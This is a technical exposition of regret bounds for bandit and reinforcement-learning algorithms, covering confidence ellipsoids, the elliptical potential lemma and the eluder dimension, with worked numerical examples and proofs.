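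Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, obtained the first expected-regret bound of order √(H³SAT) with no logarithmic factor. They trace the factor to the bonus, which in earlier algorithms contains the same log(T/δ) however often the learner has visited a state-action pair, because the estimates must stay optimistic in every episode. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, puts the visit count inside the logarithm, which then shrinks as visits accumulate, as MOSS did for bandits in 2009. These smaller bonuses no longer give confidence bounds that hold throughout the run, so the estimates can fall below the true values and the usual optimism argument doesn't apply. The proof instead bounds how far below they fall, weighted by how often the learner visits the pairs concerned.

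The sample complexity follows from the regret. When the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, a learner needs about HSA/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, which is 2 million in the example with ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a learner with a simulator that lets it sample any state and action cannot improve on this order. So in the worst case, having to reach states by acting increases the number of episodes needed in tabular problems by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

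Regret bounds based on confidence-set widths can also be loose. When an adversary sets the losses in each episode and the learner does not know the transitions, earlier analyses bounded the effect of the unknown transitions by the width of a confidence set. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, instead estimate that effect from the data and add the estimate to the losses their algorithm uses. This improves the earlier regret bound of HS√(AT) by a factor of √S and matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

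### Linear rewards and the confidence ellipsoid

Counting fails when there are many actions, because most of them have a count of zero. Linear bandits avoid this problem by making every action's mean reward depend on the same unknown vector θ⋆. Each action a has a known feature vector φ(a) with d entries, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ⋆, φ(a)⟩. Both θ⋆ and φ(a) have length at most 1. The dose model is the case d = 1, where the feature is the dose itself.

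Write xₛ for the feature vector of the action played in round s. The learner keeps the matrix

Vₜ = I + Σ xₛ xₛᵀ, summed over rounds s before t,

where I is the identity matrix. The fit θ̂ₜ minimises the squared error plus |θ|², a small penalty that makes the fit unique. The confidence set contains every θ with

(θ − θ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (θ − θ̂ₜ) ≤ βₜ.

The left-hand side is the distance Dₜ from the previous section plus |θ − θ̂ₜ|². The set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂ₜ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its width at an action with feature vector x is 2√(βₜ · xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).

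The ordinary bandit is the special case in which the arms have feature vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Vₜ is then diagonal, and xᵀVₜ⁻¹x is 1/(n + 1) for an arm played n times. In the dose model, a trial of dose x adds x² to Vₜ, so four trials at half the dose narrow the set as much as one trial at the full dose.

In two dimensions the confidence set is an ellipse, and three plays are enough to show how it changes. If we fix the radius at β = 1 and ignore the movement of the centre, it is a circle of radius 1 before any data.

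The learner first plays the feature vector (1, 0). The circular confidence set shrinks to 0.71 of its original width and keeps its full height. The learner then plays (0.6, 0.8), which narrows the ellipse along that vector and tilts its long axis, previously vertical, about 27 degrees to the left. Playing (0, 1) last reduces the height and leaves a rounder ellipse with half-axes of 0.71 and 0.58, the shorter one along (0.6, 0.8).

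| Half-width at | Start | After (1, 0) | After (0.6, 0.8) | After (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Area relative to start | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The first play reduces the half-width at (0.6, 0.8) from 1 to 0.91, even though the learner has not tried that action. It does not change the half-width at (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the vector played. Each play narrows the set most along the feature vector played, and less in other directions that are not orthogonal to it.

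### The elliptical potential lemma

Let uₜ = xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ, so that the width at the action played in round t is 2√(βₜuₜ). The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the uₜ for any sequence of feature vectors of length at most 1, however the learner chooses them:

Σ uₜ ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

The proof follows the determinant of Vₜ. Let y = Vₜ^(−1/2) xₜ, whose squared length is uₜ. Then

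Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + xₜxₜᵀ = Vₜ^(1/2) (I + yyᵀ) Vₜ^(1/2).

The matrix I + yyᵀ stretches vectors along y by the factor 1 + uₜ and leaves those orthogonal to y unchanged, so its determinant is 1 + uₜ. This gives the determinant identity

det Vₜ₊₁ = (1 + uₜ) · det Vₜ.

Since det V₁ = 1, det V_{T+1} is the product of the factors 1 + uₜ over the T rounds, and its logarithm is Σ log(1 + uₜ). Every uₜ lies between 0 and 1 because Vₜ is never smaller than the identity, and on that range u ≤ 2 log(1 + u). Hence Σ uₜ ≤ 2 log det V_{T+1}.

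The last step is to bound the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's d eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which starts at d and grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds their sum is at most d + T. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d.

With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the total is at most 20 × log 1,001, or about 138, so the average uₜ is at most 0.014. By comparison, uₜ is 1 for a unit vector in an unexplored direction. The bound is within a factor of two of the worst case, since playing ten orthogonal unit vectors 1,000 times each gives a total of about 75.

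Geometrically, the lemma limits how much the ellipsoid can shrink at a fixed radius. Its volume is proportional to 1/√(det Vₜ), so a play with a large uₜ removes a large share of the volume. In this example, the logarithm of the determinant can reach at most 69, and each round with uₜ above 0.1 adds at least 0.095 to it. There can therefore be at most 725 such rounds among the 10,000.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the argument for the elliptical potential lemma to 1979 work by Lai, Robbins and Wei. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) gives another proof. The starting matrix matters only a little. If it is 0.01 times the identity, the first uₜ can be as large as 100, but the lemma still holds with each uₜ capped at 1, and the total rises from 138 to 230. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends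 the lemma to starting matrices close to zero and to powers of the width other than the square.

### Regret in linear bandits

The regret bound also needs the radius. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the covering number that the general construction uses. Let η be the noise parameter and let z be the sum of the vectors εₛxₛ/η, where εₛ is the noise in round s. For each fixed vector v, the process

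exp( ⟨v, z⟩ − ½ vᵀ(Vₜ − I)v )

starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. The same therefore holds for its average over v drawn from a standard normal distribution. That average has a closed form, exp(½ zᵀVₜ⁻¹z)/√(det Vₜ), and Ville's inequality keeps it below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms bounds the effect of the noise on the fit, and the penalty |θ|² shifts the fit by at most 1 in the same norm. The radius is therefore given by

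√βₜ = 1 + η√( 2 log(1/δ) + log det Vₜ ).

The determinant controls both the widths and the radius βₜ. For d = 10, T = 10,000, η = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, βₜ is at most 28.4, while the covering argument of the previous section gives a radius of about 388.

Regret is at most Σ 2√(βₜuₜ). Since βₜ never decreases, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ √uₜ ≤ √(T Σ uₜ),

Reg(T) ≤ 2√( β_T · T · 2d log(1 + T/d) ).

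The radius is of order d log T, so regret is of order d√T, up to a factor of log T. One √d comes from the number of directions the learner has to explore, and the other comes from the radius, which reflects the size of the class. If θ⋆ is one of only N candidates, a radius of order log N is enough, and Foster and Rakhlin's version of the bound is then of order √(dT log N), up to another logarithmic factor.

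In the running example, the regret bound is 12,500 after 10,000 rounds, which is useless, and 197,000 after a million. The bound improves when the best action beats every other by at least Δ. The regret in each round is then either zero or at least Δ, so it is at most its square divided by Δ, and the total regret is at most 8β_T d log(1 + T/d)/Δ. For Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, this bound is 78,000, and it grows only like log² T.

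The determinant also limits how often the learner must recompute its choice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues let it repeat the same action until det Vₜ doubles. The widths under the old ellipsoid are at most √2 times those under the current one, so regret grows by about that factor. The learner recomputes only about 100 times in the 10,000 rounds.

Whether d√T is the best possible rate depends on the available actions. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved in 2010 that no algorithm can improve on this order when the actions fill the unit ball. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) gives an algorithm that attains it without the extra logarithmic factors when the actions form an ellipsoid. When there are few actions, the confidence-ellipsoid method can give a loose bound. In an ordinary bandit, where d = A, its bound is of order A√T instead of √(AT), because the ellipsoid's radius covers the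 errors on all arms jointly.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) shows that when the learner sees a new set of A ≥ d actions in each round, and the sets may depend on past play, the best possible regret is of order d^(3/4) √T (log A)^(1/4), up to logarithms in d and T. With d = A = 100, the factor in front of √T falls from d to about 46. The algorithms that achieve this regret maintain exponentially many estimates, and no fast algorithm is known to achieve it.

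The lemma also applies beyond bandits. It gives regret bounds for linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and for kernel classes, where there can be infinitely many features and log det Vₜ replaces d log T.

### Beyond counts and ellipsoids

A general class has neither a count that determines the width nor a matrix whose determinant can grow only by a limited amount, so the widths may not shrink at all. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with N types of patient and two treatments. The true function predicts 1/2 for the good treatment and 0 for the bad one, for every type. The class also contains N other functions. The i-th agrees with the true function except on type i, where it predicts 0 for the good treatment and 1 for the bad one.

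Suppose the patients arrive one type after another and the rewards have no noise. When type i first appears, the i-th function fits all earlier data perfectly, so it is in the confidence set whatever the radius. The optimistic learner follows it, gives the bad treatment and loses 1/2. The width at that decision is 1, as it was for every earlier type. With N = 1,000, the learner loses 500 units of reward over the first 1,000 patients, although the logarithm of the class size is only 6.9.

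A general class therefore needs a direct measure, as Russo and Van Roy conclude. The three cases suggest counting surprising decisions, where a decision in a sequence is surprising if two functions in the class agree on all earlier decisions but disagree on that one. A sequence can contain at most A surprising decisions with A unrelated arms, and at most d with linear rewards, because each one must add a new direction to those already played. In the example with patients, the bad treatment is surprising for each new type, so the count is at least N.

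## The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy open their 2013 paper on the eluder dimension with a politician who wants to hide a position from reporters. The politician has to keep making statements that the reporters could not have worked out from the earlier ones. The eluder dimension counts how many statements the politician can make before the reporters know the position. In a bandit, the reporters are the learner, the position is the true reward function, and each statement is the mean reward of one action.

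The count of surprising decisions at the end of the previous section used the same idea, but it required two functions to agree exactly on all earlier decisions. That test is too strict when rewards are noisy, because the learner knows the earlier mean rewards only approximately, and functions that nearly agree on them also stay in the confidence set. The exact count also includes surprises too small to matter. Suppose a class has 1,000 functions, each of which gives a mean reward of 0.001 at its own action and 0 at the others. Almost every new action is a surprise, but no surprise can reduce the learner's reward by more than 0.001. Russo and Van Roy therefore measure agreement up to a tolerance ε.

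### The definition

Take a class F, a tolerance ε and a list of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ. A new action a is ε-dependent on the list if every pair of functions f and g in F with

√( Σ ( f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ) )² ) ≤ ε, summed over i = 1, …, n,

also satisfies f(a) − g(a) ≤ ε. In other words, near agreement on the list guarantees near agreement at a. If some pair agrees to within ε on the list but differs by more than ε at a, then a is ε-independent of the list, and that pair is its witness.

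The eluder dimension of F at tolerance ε, written dim(F, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of actions such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-independent of the actions before it. The Bellman eluder dimension applies the same definition to distributions over states and actions instead of single actions.

Small disagreements on the list add up. Two functions that differ by 0.1 at each of 30 earlier actions have a combined disagreement of about 0.55, so they cannot be a witness at tolerance 0.5. The proof below depends on the fact that the square of this combined disagreement is the distance Dₜ that defines the confidence set.

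An action is never ε-independent of a list that already contains it, because any two functions in F that agree to within ε on the list also agree to within ε at that action. So dim(F, ε) is at most the number of actions.

### A class small enough to check by hand

Let F contain three functions, P, Q and R, on three actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
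| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between P and Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference between P and R | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between Q and R | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At tolerance 0.5, every action in the sequence 1, 2, 3 is surprising. Action 1 is surprising because it has no predecessors and P and Q differ by 1 there. Action 2 is surprising because P and R differ by 1 there but by only 0.5 at action 1, which is within the tolerance. Action 3 is surprising because Q and R differ by 1 there but have a combined disagreement of only 0.5 on actions 1 and 2. No such sequence can be longer, because there are only three actions.

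At tolerance 0.1, two functions agree on the earlier actions only if they are identical there, because the differences in the table are all 0, 0.5 or 1. Each surprising action therefore splits a group of functions that were identical on all earlier actions. Three functions can be split at most twice, and two splits are possible because action 3 separates R from P and Q, and action 1 then separates P from Q. The longest sequence therefore has length 2.

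This is why the definition takes some ε′ of at least ε. With ε alone, the measure would rise from 2 to 3 as the tolerance loosened from 0.1 to 0.5, as if more accurate predictions were easier to learn. A looser tolerance makes it harder for two functions to differ at the new action but easier for them to count as close on the earlier ones, and either effect can be larger. With ε′ in the definition, dim(F, ε) is 3 for every tolerance below 1 and 0 for every tolerance of 1 or more. It never increases as ε grows, and the bound on the sum of widths relies on this property.

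The example also shows that the eluder dimension of a finite class can exceed |F| − 1, which *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) states as an upper bound. Here |F| − 1 is 2 and the dimension is 3. The splitting argument proves the bound when agreement is exact, but it fails when agreement is approximate, since P can be close to R and R close to Q while P and Q are far apart. The correct general bound, given in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021), is the number of pairs, |F|(|F| − 1)/2, because every action in the sequence needs a different pair as its witness. Li and colleagues use a variant in which one member of each witness must be the true function. This variant is never larger than the original, is enough for the regret bounds, and is at most |F| − 1.

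The name "dimension" comes from linear algebra. Suppose F contains every linear function of d features, and set ε = 0. Two linear functions that agree on some feature vectors also agree on every linear combination of them. If a new vector is not such a combination, some pair of functions agrees on the earlier vectors but differs at the new one. So 0-independence is linear independence, and the longest sequence of independent vectors has length d, as Li (2021) shows in the lecture slides *Eluder Dimension and Potential Lemma*. When ε > 0, the eluder dimension of a linear class of bounded size is of order d log(1/ε).

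### Why the VC dimension is not enough

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the standard measure of difficulty in supervised learning. For a class of functions with values 0 and 1, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. Such a class is learnable from random examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) takes this result as the model for a theory of reinforcement learning.

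Russo and Van Roy use an indicator class to show that the VC dimension cannot serve the same purpose for bandits. The class has n actions and n functions, and function i equals 1 at action i and 0 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is 1, because no function equals 1 at two actions. The supervised problem is to predict the reward of an action drawn at random, and a learner that always predicts 0 is wrong on only one action in n. With n = 1,000, it is right 99.9% of the time without any data.

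In the bandit problem, the learner searches for the one action with reward 1. Even without noise, each failed try rules out only one function. If the rewarding action is equally likely to be any of the n actions, the best a learner can do is never repeat a failed action, and it then fails (n − 1)/2 times on average. For n = 1,000, it loses about 500 units of reward. If the actions are all the numbers between 0 and 1, with one function for each, the VC dimension is still 1, but the learner almost surely never finds the rewarding action, and its regret after T rounds is T.

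To show how the eluder dimension differs from the VC dimension, Russo and Van Roy restate the VC dimension in terms of independence. An action is VC-independent of a set of actions if, for any f and g in F, some function in F agrees with f at the action and with g on the set. The VC dimension is then the size of the largest set in which every action is VC-independent of the others. In the indicator class, any two actions are VC-dependent, because a reward of 1 at one of them would reveal a reward of 0 at the other. But the learner almost always observes 0, which reveals very little. VC-dependence means only that an observation could be informative, while a learner that has to search needs a guarantee that it will be. Eluder dependence therefore requires any two functions that agree on the earlier actions to agree at the new one.

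Both of Russo and Van Roy's 2013 papers give the eluder dimension of the indicator class as n, but under their definition it is n − 1. For a tolerance below 1, functions i and j agree on the earlier actions only if those actions include neither i nor j, and the functions differ only at i and j. A new action i therefore needs a partner j that the learner has not tried either. Once the learner has tried n − 1 actions without success, only one function is left and the reward of the last action is certain. Adding a function that is 0 everywhere makes the dimension n, because that function can be the partner for every action. Li and colleagues include it in their version of the class. The difference of one has no effect on any regret bound.

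The two dimensions also differ for threshold functions. Suppose that patients have a severity from 1 to n, and that function i predicts 1 for severities of i or more and 0 below, with one further function that predicts 0 for everyone. The VC dimension is 1 again. The eluder dimension is n, because if patients arrive in order of increasing severity, each one can be a surprise. A learner that could choose the order could test the middle severity first, halve the set of candidates with each test, and need about 10 tests for n = 1,000. The eluder dimension is larger because it measures the worst case over sequences, in which the learner stays uncertain for as long as possible.

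Li and colleagues proved that, for two-valued functions, these two patterns are the only sources of a large eluder dimension. They take a long surprising sequence and ask, for each pair of an earlier witness and a later action, whether the witness agrees with the true function at that action. By Ramsey's theorem, a long enough sequence contains a long subsequence in which the answer is the same for every pair. If the answer is always yes, the subsequence looks like the indicator class, and its greatest possible length is called the star number. If the answer is always no, it looks like the threshold class, and its greatest possible length is the threshold dimension. If m is the larger of these two numbers, the eluder dimension is at least m and at most 4ᵐ. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) shows that the star number equals the VC dimension of the collection of version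 spaces, which are the sets of functions that remain consistent with some data. For the indicator class, this VC dimension is n − 1, while the VC dimension of the class itself is 1.

### How often the confidence set can be wide

Russo and Van Roy's Proposition 3 connects the eluder dimension to the confidence-set method. Let Cₜ contain every function within distance βₜ of the least-squares fit, where βₜ never decreases, and write β for the radius in round T. Call a round wide if the width of the set at the action played, wₜ(aₜ), exceeds ε. Then, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of actions,

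number of wide rounds up to T ≤ ( 4β/ε² + 1 ) · dim(F, ε).

The proof compares two limits on how many separate groups of earlier rounds a wide round can depend on.

*A wide round depends on few disjoint groups.* If round t is wide, Cₜ contains functions f and g with f(aₜ) − g(aₜ) > ε. If aₜ is ε-dependent on a group of earlier rounds, the squared differences between f and g over that group must sum to more than ε², since otherwise dependence would give f(aₜ) − g(aₜ) ≤ ε. So if aₜ is ε-dependent on K disjoint groups, Dₜ(f, g) > Kε². Both f and g lie within √β of the fit in the distance √Dₜ, so the triangle inequality gives √Dₜ(f, g) ≤ 2√β. Hence K ≤ 4β/ε².

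*In a long run of wide rounds, some round depends on many groups.* Suppose there are τ wide rounds. Let d = dim(F, ε), and let K be the largest integer with Kd < τ, so that K ≥ τ/d − 1. Take K empty bins, go through the wide rounds in order, and put each round into a bin whose contents it is ε-independent of, if there is one. An empty bin always qualifies, because some pair of functions differs by more than ε at the action of a wide round. Within each bin, every action is ε-independent of those placed before it, so no bin can hold more than d rounds. The bins therefore hold at most Kd < τ rounds in total, so some wide round fits into no bin. That round is ε-dependent on each of K disjoint groups of earlier wide rounds.

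Combining the two limits gives τ/d − 1 ≤ 4β/ε², which rearranges to the proposition.

If the arms are unrelated, a round depends on a bin if the bin already contains the same arm. Each bin therefore holds at most one play of each arm, and repeated plays of one arm go into different bins. With A arms, the proposition gives A(4β/ε² + 1) wide rounds. The interval calculation in the previous section gives the same number, since an arm's width stays above ε only until it has about 4β/ε² plays. Li's slides describe the linear case with exact agreement, where a full bin holds d independent vectors. These span the whole space, so every later action depends on that bin.

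For 1,000 functions and a failure probability of 5%, the radius β was 19.8. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a dimension of 10, the bound is therefore (316.8 + 1) × 10, or about 3,180 wide rounds. For a tolerance of 0.1 it is about 79,000, because the count grows like 1/ε². These numbers are large because the noise is large. If the rewards have no noise, the learner can set β to zero, and the bound falls to d wide rounds. For the indicator class, d is n − 1, which is the number of failures a search produces in the worst case.

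The argument depends very little on squared error or bandits, and later papers have adapted it. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) measures disagreement on past actions with one function and disagreement at the new action with another, then sorts rounds into disjoint groups in the same way. *Eluder dimension* replaces the squares with absolute values. The squared version for F at tolerance ε is the same as the absolute version at tolerance ε² for the class of squared differences, so the newer form loses no generality and also suits losses such as log-likelihood. In *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026), the learner maximises an objective from prospect theory, a model of how people weigh risky outcomes. Once the paper bounds this learner's regret by the widths at the chosen arms, the original 2013 definition and count apply unchanged.

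### From a count to a sum

Regret is at most the sum of the widths, so the remaining step is to turn the count into a bound on that sum. Let d now stand for dim(F, 1/T), and assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Russo and Van Roy's Lemma 2 is, up to a small change described below,

Σ wₜ(aₜ) ≤ 1 + d + 4√(dβT), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

To prove it, sort the T widths from largest to smallest. Those of at most 1/T add up to at most 1. Now consider the k-th largest width, for k greater than d, and suppose it exceeds some ε of at least 1/T. Then at least k rounds are wider than ε. By the proposition, k is at most (4β/ε² + 1) · dim(F, ε). Since the dimension never increases with the tolerance, dim(F, ε) is at most d. This is the step that would fail if the definition used ε alone. Solving for ε gives ε ≤ √(4βd/(k − d)), and because this is true for every ε below the k-th largest width,

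k-th largest width ≤ √( 4βd/(k − d) ).

The d largest widths add up to at most d, since none exceeds 1. The others add up to at most 2√(βd) times the sum of 1/√j for j up to T, and that sum is at most 2√T, as in the tabular case. The total is therefore at most 1 + d + 4√(dβT).

In the running example, 4βd is 792, so the bound on the k-th largest width is useless for the first 800 or so widths. It falls to 0.5 at k ≈ 3,180 and 0.28 at k = 10,000.

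Russo and Van Roy's paper on the eluder dimension uses a smaller tolerance, 1/T², which changes the leading 1 to 1/T and can make d slightly larger. Their other 2013 paper, on posterior sampling, uses 1/T. For unrelated arms, the main term is 4√(AβT), as in the tabular calculation.

### The regret bound and its two factors

For a class of N functions and rewards between 0 and 1, the radius is β = 2 log(N/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the optimistic learner therefore satisfies

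Reg(T) ≤ 1 + d + 4√( 2dT log(N/δ) ),

which is of order √(dT log N). The number of actions does not appear in it. For an infinite class, the logarithm of the covering number takes the place of log N. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and d = 10, the bound is about 5,640 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.56 per round, and about 56,300 after a million rounds, or 0.056 per round. It is below the trivial bound of T only after about 3,200 rounds. Since the sum of widths also bounds the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, a bound of the same form holds there, with log(2NT) in place of log(N/δ) and a slightly larger lower-order term. That comes to about 7,350 for the same 10,000 rounds.

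The factor log N accounts for noise, because the radius must be large enough to allow for every function that might fit the data by luck. Suppose a doctor has two treatments whose success rates are known to add up to 1. Each function then predicts θ for one treatment and 1 − θ for the other, for one of N values of θ. Any two functions differ by the same amount at both treatments, so the eluder dimension is 1. A trial of either treatment is equally informative about both, so the learner only has to average out the noise.

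The factor d accounts for exploration. It measures how many times the learner can face an action whose value is not determined by earlier data. The indicator class is the extreme case, with a dimension of 999 for 1,000 functions, and the problem is hard even without noise.

The dimension also affects the bound much more than the number of functions does. Going from 1,000 functions to a million adds only about 30% to the bound, as it did to the width, while increasing the dimension from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. Adding candidate functions therefore increases the bound little by itself, but may increase it a lot if the new functions let the values of distant actions vary independently.

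For linear functions with d parameters, both factors are of order d up to logarithms, so the bound matches the ellipsoid analysis. For A unrelated arms, both factors are of order A, and the bound is as loose as the ellipsoid analysis.

### Where the set stays wide

The proposition limits how often the confidence set is wide at the actions the learner takes, but not how wide it is at other actions. In the three-round example, candidates Y and Z differed on the worse arm throughout. This difference adds no regret while the best arm is available, but it can matter if that arm is withdrawn and the learner has to choose among the others.

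The proposition also does not limit when the wide rounds occur. In the running example, at most about 3,180 rounds have a width above 0.5, but these need not be the earliest ones. Russo and Van Roy allow the set of available actions to change from round to round, as when each patient is different, and the bound holds for any sequence of actions. If a new type of patient first arrives in round 100,000, the set can be wide in that round even if it was narrow for every earlier patient. The bound alone therefore does not guarantee that exploration is finished after a fixed number of rounds.

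A small eluder dimension guarantees low regret for a class of moderate size, but some classes with a very large dimension are also easy to learn. In the threshold example, the eluder dimension is n, but a doctor who can choose which patient to treat only has to pick the most severe case, because that patient benefits if any patient does.

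## Which model classes have a small eluder dimension

A regret bound of order √(dT log N) is useful only when the eluder dimension d is moderate. The table gives the dimension at tolerance ε for the main classes, up to constant factors. Here S is the largest allowed length of the parameter vector (in earlier sections it was the number of states), and feature vectors have length at most 1.

| Class | Eluder dimension |
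|---|---|
| N functions | at most N(N − 1)/2 |
| N functions with two values | between log₂ N and N − 1 |
| Linear functions of d features | d log(S/ε) |
| Generalised linear functions with slopes between μ and L | at most d(L/μ)² log(SL/ε) |
| Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d inputs | at most ε^(−d/ν) |
| Parity functions of d bits | d |
| A single ReLU unit with d inputs | at least (S/4ε)^((d−1)/2) |

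### Functions with two values

The upper bounds for finite classes come from the previous section. Hanneke adds a lower bound of log₂ N for functions with two values. The proof is to repeatedly pick an action on which the remaining functions disagree and keep the larger of the two groups, until one function is left. Each action is a surprise, and each step keeps at least half of the functions, so the sequence has at least log₂ N actions. A class of 1,000 functions has a dimension of at least 10, and the indicator class of that size has a dimension of 999, the largest possible.

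This bound implies that log N is at most d, so the regret bound for a two-valued class is at most of order d√T. If a two-valued class is infinite, the sequence never ends, so the eluder dimension is infinite too. For example, straight-line classifiers in the plane have an infinite eluder dimension even though their VC dimension is only 3.

Hanneke also shows that the eluder dimension of a two-valued class equals the largest number of times the set of functions consistent with the data can shrink, so it is an exact measure of shrinkage when rewards have no noise.

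A finite eluder dimension requires a finite star number and a finite threshold dimension, so two other learning problems must also be easy. The star number governs how many labels an active learner needs, meaning one that chooses which examples are labelled. The threshold dimension is finite exactly when an online learner can predict labels in any order with a bounded number of mistakes. Li and colleagues show that the previous section's upper bound of 4ᵐ, where m is the larger of the two numbers, cannot be replaced by a polynomial in m. They use random constructions to find classes with eluder dimension N in which both numbers are of order log N.

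The same characterisation fails for real-valued functions, at least with the definitions Li and colleagues try. In their counterexample, function j is 0 at actions before j, ε at action j and 0.99ε at later actions. The eluder dimension of this class grows with the number of functions, while its star number is 2 and its threshold dimension is 1.

For real-valued classes, Hanneke gives a different answer based on covering numbers. Two functions that differ by less than ε everywhere cannot make a point count toward the dimension at tolerance ε, so an infinite class can have a finite dimension. Hanneke proves that the dimension is finite at every tolerance exactly when the covering number N(F, ε) is finite for every ε. The dimension at ε is at most 4 N(F, ε/4) and, up to a logarithmic factor, at least of order log N(F, 3ε).

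A finite eluder dimension can still be very large. One example is the class of functions on the cube [0, 1]ᵏ whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. This class has finite covering numbers. But for each point of a grid with spacing 0.1, it contains a function that equals 0.1 at that point and zero at all the other grid points. At tolerances just below 0.1, the dimension is therefore at least 11ᵏ, or about 26 billion for k = 10.

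### Linear functions

In the dose model, where f(a) = θa, the eluder dimension at ε = 0.1 is 8, even though one noiseless trial is enough to find θ. An error in θ has a larger effect at larger doses, so increasing doses can keep surprising a learner that knows the earlier rewards only approximately. The first dose has to exceed 0.1, and each later dose is surprising only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier ones, so that sum more than doubles every time. The longest sequence is doses slightly above 0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8, since the next would have to exceed the maximum dose of 1. Because of the doubling, the dimension grows like log(1/ε), and it is 15 at ε = 0.01 and 21 at ε = 0.001.

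With d features, the determinant from the elliptical potential lemma takes the place of the sum of squares. Suppose that θ and θ′ are the witness for a surprising action x, and let v = θ − θ′, which has length at most 2S. Define

V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the earlier actions, with λ = (ε/2S)².

The combined disagreement on the earlier actions is at most ε, so vᵀVv ≤ ε² + 4S²λ = 2ε². The disagreement at x is ⟨v, x⟩ > ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives xᵀV⁻¹x > 1/2, so each surprise multiplies the determinant of V by more than 3/2. After n surprises, the determinant has grown by a factor of at most (1 + n/(dλ))ᵈ. Therefore

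n log(3/2) < d log(1 + n/(dλ)),

which makes n at most of order d log(S/ε). For d = 10 and S = 1, the dimension is at most 224 at ε = 0.1 and 469 at ε = 0.001. Li and colleagues include a proof that this order is the best possible when the feature vectors fill the unit ball.

The bound covers any class that is linear in known features of the action. Cubic polynomials in two variables, for example, are linear functions of 10 monomials.

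The eluder dimension does not shrink when only a few features matter. If the reward depends on a single unknown feature out of d, the logarithm of the covering number falls from order d to order log d, because there are far fewer functions. But an action that isolates one feature may reveal nothing about the others, so d such actions can each be surprising given the earlier ones, and the eluder dimension is still at least d. Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* that the eluder dimension essentially reflects the size of the surrounding vector space and does not capture structure such as sparsity.

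### Kernel classes

A kernel class is a linear class that may have infinitely many features and whose parameter vectors have length at most S. The learner uses only the kernel k(x, y), the inner product of the feature vectors of x and y, and never computes the features.

The proof for linear functions used the number of features only to bound the determinant. For a kernel class, the logarithm of the determinant's growth is the information gain,

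log det( I + K/λ ),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the chosen actions. Let γₙ be the largest information gain from any n actions. By the same argument, n surprises require n log(3/2) < γₙ. Huang and colleagues also prove a converse: if an action adds more than log 2 to the information gain, it is ε-independent of the earlier ones. The eluder dimension is therefore roughly the number of actions at which γₙ stops growing in proportion to n. The two agree up to a factor logarithmic in 1/ε. Jin and colleagues independently proved the upper bound, which they use to show that kernel versions of MDPs have a low eluder dimension.

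How fast γₙ grows depends on the smoothness of the functions. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, determined the rate, up to constants, for the two most common families of kernels. For fixed λ and d inputs, γ_T is of order T^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, and of order (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d for the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are infinitely smooth.

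Their proof approximates each function by its values on a grid of about Mᵈ points. For a Matérn kernel, this leaves an error of order M^(−ν), so the class behaves as if it had about Mᵈ + (T/λ)M^(−2ν) features. Choosing M to minimize this number gives the rate. Some earlier bounds assumed that the kernel's eigenfunctions were uniformly bounded, but as far as Janz and colleagues know, nobody had verified this for either family.

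For Matérn kernels, setting γₙ proportional to n, with λ of order ε², gives an eluder dimension of order at most ε^(−d/ν). With ν = 5/2 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, this bound is about 40 for two input dimensions and 100 million for ten.

The regret bound in the previous section used a tolerance of 1/T, which is too small when the dimension grows this quickly. At a larger tolerance ε, the widths below ε add up to at most εT, and the rest add up to about √(dim(F, ε)·βT). Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order √(βTγ_T), the same order that a direct analysis based on information gain gives. Ignoring the factor √β, this is about T^0.64 for two inputs and T^0.83 for ten.

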